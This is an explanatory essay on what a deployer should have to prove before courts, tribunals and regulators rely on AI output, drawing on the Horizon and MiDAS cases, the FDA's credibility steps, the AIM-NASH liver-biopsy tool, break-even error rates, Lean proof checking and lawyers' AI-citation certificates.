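# What a deployer should have to show before an institution accepts AI output

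## Who has to prove that an AI output can be relied on

Courts, hospitals, regulators and public agencies now receive AI output such as summaries of records, readings of scans and drafts of decisions. Before an institution acts on this output, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Lawyers call the duty to establish a disputed point the burden of proof. The party with the burden loses if the evidence falls short, so who bears it determines the outcome when there is little evidence, as is usually the case when an AI system is put to a new use.

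Suppose a disability tribunal decides 20,000 appeals a year, each with a medical file that may run to hundreds of pages. A contractor offers the tribunal an AI-written summary of every file, using a language model it licenses from another company, and says the summaries are accurate. The contractor is the deployer, the body that uses an AI system and offers its output to an institution. The company that built the model is the developer, and the tribunal is the institution that has to decide whether to act on the output. Nobody has yet systematically checked the summaries against the files. Either the contractor has to prove that the summaries are accurate, or a claimant who distrusts one has to prove that it is inaccurate.

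### Bringing evidence and persuading

"Burden of proof" covers two duties, which can fall on different parties. The first is to bring enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. The second is to persuade the decision-maker, to whatever standard applies, once all the evidence is in. A draft US court rule on suspected deepfakes, described by the law firm Baker Botts, would have divided these duties between the parties. A party who objected to a recording would first have had to bring some evidence that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the recording would then have had to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

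The tribunal could adopt the same split, using every summary until a claimant points to a mistake and only then asking the contractor for proof. This compromise depends on claimants being able to find the mistakes, and someone who is ill, has no lawyer and faces a 400-page file may well miss them.

Suppose nobody knows how often a summary contains a critical error, meaning one that could change the tribunal's decision or cause serious harm. The rate might be 1 file in 100 or 1 in 10. If claimants carry the duty to persuade, the tribunal uses the summaries, and between 200 and 2,000 files a year go to a decision with a critical error in the summary. If the contractor carries it, the tribunal goes on reading the files as before, and claimants still face the delays and whatever errors the human readers miss. Both defaults have drawbacks, but the second gives the contractor more reason to find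 out the true rate, because it has to test the summaries or give up the contract. Under the first, the contractor wins when nobody knows the rate, so it has little reason to pay for a test.

### What "reliable" has to mean

The contractor said "accurate", which covers less than the tribunal needs. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, which here means how far the summary matches the file. Consistency means that repeated runs on the same file yield the same summary, though a system can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time. Psychologists and statisticians often use "reliability" for consistency alone, whereas lawyers tend to mean trustworthiness in general, so a deployer can switch between the two meanings without anybody noticing.

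Validity means measuring the right thing. A disability tribunal typically needs to know what a person can do, such as how far she can walk and whether she could do it again the next day. A summary might list every diagnosis and drug correctly, and come out the same on each run, but still be poor evidence of what she can do.

A good general record is also weak evidence of reliability in a particular domain. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) notes that systems trained on data often do badly when the data they are used on differ even slightly from the training data, as when image recognition fails under new lighting. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but a high score on medical exam questions still does not measure how a model handles forty pages of scanned, handwritten psychiatric notes.

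### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

England and Wales have tried both requiring proof that a computer was working properly and presuming that it was. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document to prove a fact only after showing that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the contents. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, as the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, had recommended in 1997. Since 2000, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have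 been faulty, and the party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was not.

The defendant has only the lighter duty, to bring some evidence, but that evidence is in the other side's system. Members of the House of Lords pressing for reform argued in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that a defendant is unlikely to have it without access to the computer.

The Post Office prosecutions are the best-known result. Horizon was the accounting software in Post Office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office pursued the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, which was not working properly. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster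 prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported slow progress in reviewing about 100 further prosecutions, which the benefits department (DWP) had brought with the Post Office's support.

The presumption's role in these miscarriages of justice is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, which is sympathetic to the subpostmasters, reports no known case against one of them in which anybody quoted the presumption. The UK government attributed the miscarriages to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and argued that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court. Both points are fair, but concealment and the burden of proof are compatible explanations. The presumption can let a prosecutor win by keeping quiet about a system's faults, while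 a prosecutor who had to prove that the system worked would have to open its fault records or lie about them.

Reform has moved slowly. The government's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, proposed to limit any change to evidence generated by software, including AI, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have restored section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Her milder version in March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it on 10 March, according to Parallel Parliament, trusting the minister to address the problem through court rules and guidance to prosecutors.

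A narrower proposal followed. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. Members had talked about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked, according to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists the draft under hearsay evidence and gives its purpose as encouraging compliance with conditions that statute already imposes. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October, but it omitted the draft and did not change the hearsay part. As of late 2026, the presumption still applies.

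Bringing back section 69 would in any case do little about AI. A language model that invents a symptom is operating properly in the old sense, because nothing has broken and it produces its correct sentences in the same way. It is more useful to ask how often such a system is wrong. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated, partly because AI systems that work on probabilities give uncertain outputs in normal use.

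### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. The agency sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for an answer. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could enter a finding of fraud without any member of staff looking at the file, and the penalty could reach four times the benefits in dispute. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the agency often sent the questionnaires to online accounts they had stopped using.

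The agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and reversed 93 percent of them. In a wider review, 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. These percentages are shares of the fraud findings, not of all the claims that MiDAS processed, but they are the relevant figures for a person who had received a fraud finding.

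MiDAS may well have been right that two records differed. But a payroll date or an employer's mistake can cause a discrepancy, and fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not measure. This was a failure of validity, and checking whether the computer was running properly would not have exposed it. The agency also put the burden of proof on the people it accused and treated their silence as proof of fraud, so it could issue findings for almost two years without knowing how many were wrong.

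### Why the deployer should carry it, and the case against

The deployer is in the best position to know whether an AI output can be relied on. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite earlier legal work on how far courts and injured people are at a disadvantage against the experts who build a system. Baroness Kidron raised the same difficulty in the March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, when she asked the minister how a person can contest an output without proper access to the system behind it. Those who run a system may also prefer not to publicise its faults. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points to a cover-up within the English courts service of a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or appear to have disappeared.

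The deployer is often not the developer, which qualifies this argument. The tribunal's contractor licenses its model and may know little about how the developer trained it. But the contractor can require disclosure in its contract or choose another supplier, and it can compare summaries with files without knowing how the model works. A claimant can do only the last of these, and only for her own file.

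Testing also takes far less work if the deployer does it. Suppose a trained reader needs two hours to check one summary against its file (the figure is invented, like the case). A test on 400 files would take the contractor 800 hours, once. If all 20,000 claimants had to check their own summaries, that would take 40,000 hours every year. Each claimant would know about only one summary, and nobody would know the error rate unless somebody collected the results. The subpostmasters were in much the same position, since each could see the figures for one branch while the Post Office could see them all.

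The contractor collects a fee and the tribunal saves reading time, but the claimant loses her benefits over a missing paragraph. A party that takes the profit and bears none of the loss will tend to pay for too little testing. Putting the burden of proof on that party is one way to make it pay for more.

The main argument against requiring proof, which often gets too little weight, is that proof takes time and money, so useful systems arrive late or never. If the AI summaries would miss half as many important facts as tired human readers do, every month of testing leaves claimants with the worse method. Nobody required the human readers to prove their error rate either. A small firm that cannot afford the test will not bid. British ministers of both main parties have made a version of this argument about computer evidence. Baroness Kidron's speech, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness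 Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, quotes one minister warning of unnecessary delays in every type of court and another warning that almost all criminal cases rely on computers to some extent.

There is some weak evidence on the other side. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords in March that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory authentication procedure. He said criminal justice in those countries has not stopped functioning. But he was summarising a minister's letter, which is thin support for a claim about the burden of such rules, and authentication may show only that nobody has tampered with a record, not that the record is correct. Mayer Brown add that the English civil courts lost their equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and never acquired a presumption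 to replace it.

The worry about delay seems to bear mostly on how much proof an institution should require, and for which outputs. It is a serious objection to requiring an expert for every email and breathalyser reading, but a much weaker one to requiring one test of a system that will produce 20,000 summaries a year, since the burden per file is then small and a single flaw can repeat across thousands of decisions.

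### Proof beforehand and liability afterwards

People harmed by an AI system can sue its deployer, but only after the damage is done, and they usually have to prove that there was negligence or a defect and that it caused the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. They concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof, because an expert would face serious technical difficulties even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, partly does this. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases, for example when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows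 that the defect or link is likely.

Even a generous presumption helps only people who know something went wrong. If a summary leaves out a consultant's letter, the claimant may never learn why she lost. This is a reason for the tribunal to ask for proof that the summaries are reliable before it accepts the first one.

Some institutions already place the burden of proof on the party that wants its evidence or product accepted. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal courts admit expert testimony only if the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, requires the makers of many kinds of diagnostic software to submit evidence before selling it. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft and its flight software only after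 the applicant shows that they meet safety requirements.

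## Stating the use and the error that can be tolerated

Nobody can test the contractor's claim that its model is accurate, because the claim doesn't specify which cases count or what makes an output wrong. An error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of cases, so it depends on both. The same model may do far worse on handwritten notes than on typed letters. Omitting the date of a blood test rarely matters to a disability appeal, but it could decide a negligence claim.

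The model is also only part of what produces a summary. Someone scans the file, other software turns the images into text, and the contractor's instructions tell the model what to look for. A change to any of these can change the summary even if the model stays the same. A test result therefore applies to a particular configuration, meaning one version of the model with its instructions, settings and surrounding software.

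The contractor could make the narrower claim that fewer than 1 in 100 summaries contain a critical error when version 4 of its system, as configured on a stated date, summarises adult claimants' medical files, typed or handwritten. The claim would also specify that the summaries are for tribunal members who read them before deciding what the claimant can do. The tribunal can test the error rate by drawing a sample of such files and having trained readers compare each with its summary. Everything in the claim except the error rate is the context of use, meaning the exact task, inputs, users and setting for which the deployer claims reliability. The evidence covers only that context, so if the contractor later wants to summarise children's files, it has to test those too.

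### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure. It covers AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA wrote it after receiving more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016. Its recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has not yet finalised the draft it published in January 2025. In July 2026, Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

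The company first states the question the model will help answer (step 1) and the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question (step 2). The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, and would rely only on a model to identify them. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks from images whether each vial holds the right volume. The manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch.

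Step 3 is to rate the risk. The FDA uses a grid that combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. Drug A's model is high on both, so the risk is high. For Drug B the consequence is also high, because a wrong volume can lead to a wrong dose, but the batch measurements keep the model's influence low, so the overall risk is medium.

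The company then plans how to show that the model is credible (step 4). The plan describes how the company built the model and how it will test the model on data kept separate from the development data. If a person will work with the model, the test has to measure how well the two perform together. The FDA strongly encourages the company to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out (step 5). The company then documents the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use (step 7). If the evidence falls short, the company can use other evidence to rely less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or give up the use.

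The tribunal could follow the same steps, and the third would probably cause the most argument. The consequence is high because a claimant can lose her income. The tribunal should also rate the influence as high unless members read the file or somebody does so for them. The contractor will say that the influence is low because members can always open the file, but a busy member may never do so, whereas Drug B's manufacturer measures vials from every batch.

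In the draft, the FDA wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models but gives no figures, so a company could follow all seven steps without learning what error rate is low enough.

### A liver-biopsy tool that two regulators accepted

AIM-NASH, a tool from the US company PathAI, shows how narrow a context of use can become once a regulator has examined it. The tool scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring (fibrosis). It gives separate scores for fat, inflammation, fibrosis and ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells). Researchers use these scores to choose participants and to judge whether a drug worked, but pathologists often disagree about them.

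PathAI first proposed a tool that "aids the pathologist" at screening and follow-up. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, agreed to a more specific use, recorded in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). The tool may assist a single central pathologist in phase 2 and 3 trials. The pathologist must check that the sample is good enough to score and then accept or reject each of the four scores. The laboratory must scan the slides with one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2.

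The tool's score depends partly on the scanner. The tool gave the same score every time PathAI reran it on the same image, but when three sites scanned the same slides on separate machines of the same scanner model, the scores matched only 85 to 91 percent of the time. Pairs of pathologists agreed less often, on 45 to 70 percent of slides depending on the feature.

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, with a third to break ties, and the resulting scores served as the reference standard. PathAI then measured how well pathologists using the tool, and individual pathologists working without it, agreed with that standard. It used weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For the study to succeed, the assisted pathologists'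 kappa had to be no more than 0.1 below that of the unassisted ones, even at the unfavourable end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Individual pathologists | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
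| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, on which pathologists disagree most, and made almost no difference to the other two.

The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025 because pathologists using it agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. According to PathAI (2025), drug companies that keep to the accepted use do not have to resubmit the evidence for the tool. PathAI also describes the tool as matching a consensus of pathologists, which is a stronger claim than the FDA's stated reason.

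PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnosing patients. The EMA accepted only the locked version that PathAI tested, and major changes might require a new qualification. The EMA also did not accept the tool for judging whether patients had progressed to cirrhosis, the final outcome in some trials, because PathAI had not designed its studies to confirm that use.

The EMA was more flexible about missed targets. PathAI also tested the coloured overlays that show a pathologist where the tool has found each feature. It required a success rate whose confidence interval lay entirely above 85 percent. The rate for ballooning was 87 percent, but the lower limit was 83 percent, so it missed the target. The EMA wrote that "formally, the study cannot be concluded to be successful" but accepted the overlays because they are an extra aid and a pathologist still reads the slide. In the main study, the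 tool also missed the 0.1 margin on a secondary measure, separating livers with little or no scarring from the rest. Both decisions are defensible, but an institution that sets a limit should also say beforehand what will happen if a result narrowly misses it.

The deployer needs to define what counts as an error with the same care. Under the agreed procedure, a pathologist can sign off the tool's score if her own view is within one point of it, and only a difference of two points sends the slide to a second pathologist. In the study, one-point disagreements occurred in 15 to 22 percent of cases and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2 percent. Yet in one of the drug trials that PathAI reanalysed, a one-stage improvement in scarring could be enough to count a patient as having responded. If the EMA had counted one-point differences as critical errors, both the tool and the pathologists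 would have looked far less accurate.

### The break-even error rate

For the tribunal, suppose that human readers make a critical error in 2 percent of files, that AI summaries save $120 of reading time per file, and that a critical error costs $20,000 on average, counting lost benefits, further appeals and hardship. All three figures are invented.

Write *h* for the human error rate, *a* for the AI's, *s* for the saving per file and *c* for the cost of an error. Human errors cost *h* × *c* per file on average. AI errors cost *a* × *c*, but the tribunal saves *s*. The AI comes out ahead when

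*a* × *c* − *s* < *h* × *c*, which means *a* < *h* + *s*/*c*.

With these figures, the limit is 0.02 + 120/20,000, or 2.6 percent. An AI with that error rate would make 520 critical errors across 20,000 files a year, compared with 400 for human readers. The extra 120 errors would cost $2.4 million, which equals what the tribunal would save on reading.

The formula is useful mainly because people have to state their assumptions to use it. The break-even rate rises to 4.4 percent if an error costs $5,000 and falls to 2.2 percent if it costs $60,000. The human error rate matters more here than either cost, but usually nobody has measured it. If it were actually 0.5 percent, the break-even rate would be 1.1 percent, and an AI with a 2.6 percent error rate would cost more than it saved.

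At $60 an hour for a reader, the 800-hour test described earlier costs $48,000. Spread over one year's files, that is $2.40 each, which would lower the break-even rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. For a tribunal with 200 files a year, the same test would cost $240 a file, which would be prohibitive.

### Why the tribunal may still choose 1 percent

The tribunal might nevertheless set a tolerated error rate of 1 percent, or about 200 files a year. One reason is that the formula adds up gains and losses that belong to different people. At the break-even rate of 2.6 percent, the tribunal is $2.4 million better off and claimants are $2.4 million worse off. The claimants did not agree to this exchange, and no one proposes to pay them from the savings. If the tribunal does not count its own saving against their losses, the limit falls to the human rate of 2 percent.

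The tribunal can justify lowering the limit from 2 percent to 1 only if it believes that an AI error is worse than a human one. Raising *c* for all errors isn't enough, because the formula never gives a limit below the human rate, however large *c* becomes. If the tribunal counts the saving, a 1 percent limit values an AI error at $52,000, which is 2.6 times the human figure. If it ignores the saving, the implied cost is $40,000, twice the human figure.

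One reason to think so is that a single system can make the same mistake in every file of a certain kind, while different human readers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 files consist mostly of handwritten psychiatric notes, and half of the 200 errors fall among them. The error rate is then 5 percent for people with those files and about 0.6 percent for everyone else. Tired people also misread handwriting, so errors already cluster to some extent, but a shared flaw can make the clustering much worse. The better remedy is to apply the limit to each important group as well as to the whole, since even a low overall limit can hide a bad result for a small group.

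Errors are also harder to reverse when they share a cause that nobody has noticed. A claimant who loses her benefits may lose her home before an appeal succeeds, whether a person or an AI system made the mistake. But if an AI system has been leaving out the same kind of evidence for eight months, the tribunal also has to find everyone affected.

Whether all this makes an AI error twice as bad or 2.6 times as bad is a matter of judgement, and no one can derive the figure of 1 percent. The tribunal still does better to set a limit, with reasons, before the test than to see a result of 1.7 percent and then decide whether it sounds acceptable.

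### Is this a double standard?

One objection is that the tribunal is holding the AI to a higher standard than it holds people. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 1.5 percent. It would fail a 1 percent limit, and the tribunal would keep using human readers, who would make 100 more critical errors a year than the AI and cost an extra $2.4 million. A rule meant to protect claimants would then have harmed them, and people harmed by the rejection of a system are harder to see than people harmed by its use.

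This objection seems to be a sound argument against any strict limit that an institution sets without considering the alternative. But it needs a measured human error rate, and the tribunal has only an assumed one. If the true human rate is 0.8 percent, the same AI nearly doubles the errors. People also have to satisfy an institution through training, supervision and explaining their decisions when challenged, but none of these measures how often they miss something in a 400-page file.

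Regulators do not always hold AI to a higher standard than people. The EMA and FDA accepted AIM-NASH although it brought almost no improvement on two of its four scores, and the study's margin would have allowed it to be slightly worse than the pathologists. The study also measured how much the pathologists disagreed with the expert panel. An institution worried about a double standard can likewise have human readers and the AI assess the same files and score both against the same reference standard.

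### Choosing what to compare with

A deployer can compare the AI's error rate with that of current practice, that of a median professional (a typical qualified person working alone), or a fixed limit.

Current practice is the natural standard when the AI would replace an existing process, because it is what people will get if the institution rejects the AI. The comparison has to cover the whole process. In MASH trials, AIM-NASH and one pathologist would replace a panel of several, so the EMA considered the tool's agreement with the panel more relevant than the comparison with individual pathologists. PathAI responded with an additional analysis in which the tool did slightly worse than a second panel would have, though within the 0.1 margin. Current practice is a poor standard when it is itself indefensible. By that standard, a system that was wrong in half of its fraud findings would have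 counted as a great improvement on Michigan's MiDAS.

The median professional is a fairer standard when the AI would do work the institution would otherwise give to any qualified person. It also suits tasks on which experts disagree so much that a low fixed limit on errors would make no sense. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, an earlier paper on the same liver tool, reports that the tool agreed with expert consensus on 82 percent of scores, while the average pathologist did so on 81 percent. A regulator that insisted on 99 percent would have rejected both. The weakness of this standard is that the AI may not be replacing a typical professional. If the tribunal's own readers have spent ten years on disability files, an AI that only matches a typical clinician could make the tribunal's decisions worse.

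A fixed limit is fairest when errors do serious harm to people who had no say in the choice. In aviation, for example, the authorities set numerical targets for dangerous failures. A fixed limit is also useful when nobody knows how well people do the job, or when nobody does it. It needs a reference standard that trained readers can mostly agree on. They can probably agree on whether a summary left out a consultant's letter, so a 1 percent limit is meaningful for the tribunal, though it would not be for ballooning.

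The tribunal could reasonably use a fixed limit and check it against current practice, provided it measures its human readers first, then sets the limit, and only then looks at the AI's results. If the readers make critical errors in 4 percent of files, a limit of 1 percent would exclude a system that makes them in 2 percent, and the tribunal should either raise the limit or publish its reasons for keeping it. If the readers make critical errors in only 0.5 percent of files, a limit of 1 percent is too generous.

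## Checking each output instead of proving the system

An institution needs a tolerated error rate when it has to take outputs on trust, but sometimes it can check each output instead. Suppose an AI system offers two factors of a 250-digit number. Finding them may have taken months of computing, but anyone can multiply them in a fraction of a second and see whether the product is the original number. The institution can therefore accept or reject the answer without knowing how the system works or how often it fails.

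A deployer can therefore either prove that its system is reliable or supply each output with something that lets the institution check that output. Checking outputs is sufficient only if the check meets three conditions. It has to be independent of the system, so that the flaw behind a wrong answer does not also let the answer pass. It has to take less effort than redoing the work, since otherwise the institution may as well do without the system. It also has to cover the whole claim the institution will rely on. Multiplication meets all three conditions, but most of what courts and agencies receive is harder to check.

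### What Lean checks in a mathematical proof

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal. No researcher can personally verify every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a programming language and proof checker, reduces it. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement of a theorem and the proof as Lean code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows by the rules of logic, regardless of who or what wrote it. Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs.

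Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless version that covers all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

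Lean would accept this faulty statement as well-formed code, but would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Only a person who reads the statement and its definitions can catch that mistake.

Reading the formal statement and its definitions can take a minute or many weeks. OpenAI's model proved a new result about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is at the other extreme. The company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of it, and Xena counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind the statement. The post's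 author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of the more exotic definitions.

Running the check usually takes little computing power, but not always. Anthropic asked the same author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Writing the code used to take more work than checking it, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Asking for this kind of proof is therefore more reasonable than it was two years ago.

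### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". According to Xena, around 45 percent of the papers have some Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

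The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for Lean. If 55 percent of the papers had no code, three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six (0.55³). These three also shared a single error, so they count as one observation. The better argument is that Lean's kernel checks every step, and a step that depends on a wrong sign does not follow from the one before.

The release also shows that a system's general record matters little when its outputs can be checked. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. A tribunal could not use a system that summarized only 9 percent of files well, but a mathematician can use this model because its failures on other problems don't weaken a proof that Lean accepts.

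The check still has to cover the claim. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements in the code with those in the papers, although Xena's author had no reason to expect mismatches.

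A more recent release has the same gap. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must be the ordinary smooth sphere. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying manuscripts also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The accepted proof does not cover that broader claim.

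Lean's independence from the provers is strong but imperfect. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. The release notes from Lean (2026) recommend that users who may face malicious proofs also run an up-to-date copy of nanoda, a separately written checker that did not have that bug. But nanoda accepted the false proof that exposed a later bug, according to the notes Lean published with the fix. Running several checkers reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since programmers who implement the same rules can make the same mistakes. Even so, a machine-checked proof remains about the strongest evidence anyone can attach to a single output.

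### Lawyers' promises that they checked

Some US courts now require something weaker, a certificate with each filing. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers, people representing themselves and some expert witnesses have submitted them to judges. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania tells filers to identify the AI-generated parts, name the tools and certify that they have checked every citation, according to Law360's *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. In Florida, filers must certify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", the National Law Review reports.

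A certificate is a promise from the party whose work is in doubt, so it gives the judge nothing new or independent to check, although it does make that party easier to punish. Lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, which may be why one Illinois magistrate judge withdrew his own AI order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome (Law360, *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*).

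False citations do seem to be falling. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving invented material, which had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the counts for this year:

| Period in 2026 | Cases logged |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
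| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

The last figure is probably too low because some recent cases will not have reached the database yet, but the 19 percent fall between the first and third quarters is harder to dismiss. AI use in legal work probably grew over the same months. If so, the rate per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the count.

British figures suggest the opposite. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September (Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). That is a fast rise, but the count also goes up when people look harder, and the numbers are small compared with Charlotin's.

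Certificates probably did not cause the American decline. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the patchwork of orders and sanctions, with fines of up to nearly $60,000, has done little to stop hallucinated citations. The article calls for a national rule that would be a stronger deterrent, so its argument is partly advocacy. Comparing similar courts with and without certificates would provide better evidence than either opinion.

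Looking up a citation, by contrast, is a real check because it does not depend on the model that wrote the brief. It takes a minute or two, but somebody has to do it. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for a US campaign group who were caught citing fake cases, then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. Scientific publishing has the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. A court could require a copy of each cited passage or look up the citations itself. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) explores the second option.

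Even a perfect look-up would confirm only that a cited case exists, not that it supports the point. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. Finding that kind of error requires reading the case, which takes far longer than looking it up.

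### Bug reports that come with a reproduction

Software maintainers have a better method than certificates, because they can refuse to consider a bug report unless it includes a reproduction, which is a short program or list of steps that triggers the bug on their own machine. AI can produce plausible reports faster than volunteers can investigate them, but under this rule the maintainers only need to run what the reporter has prepared.

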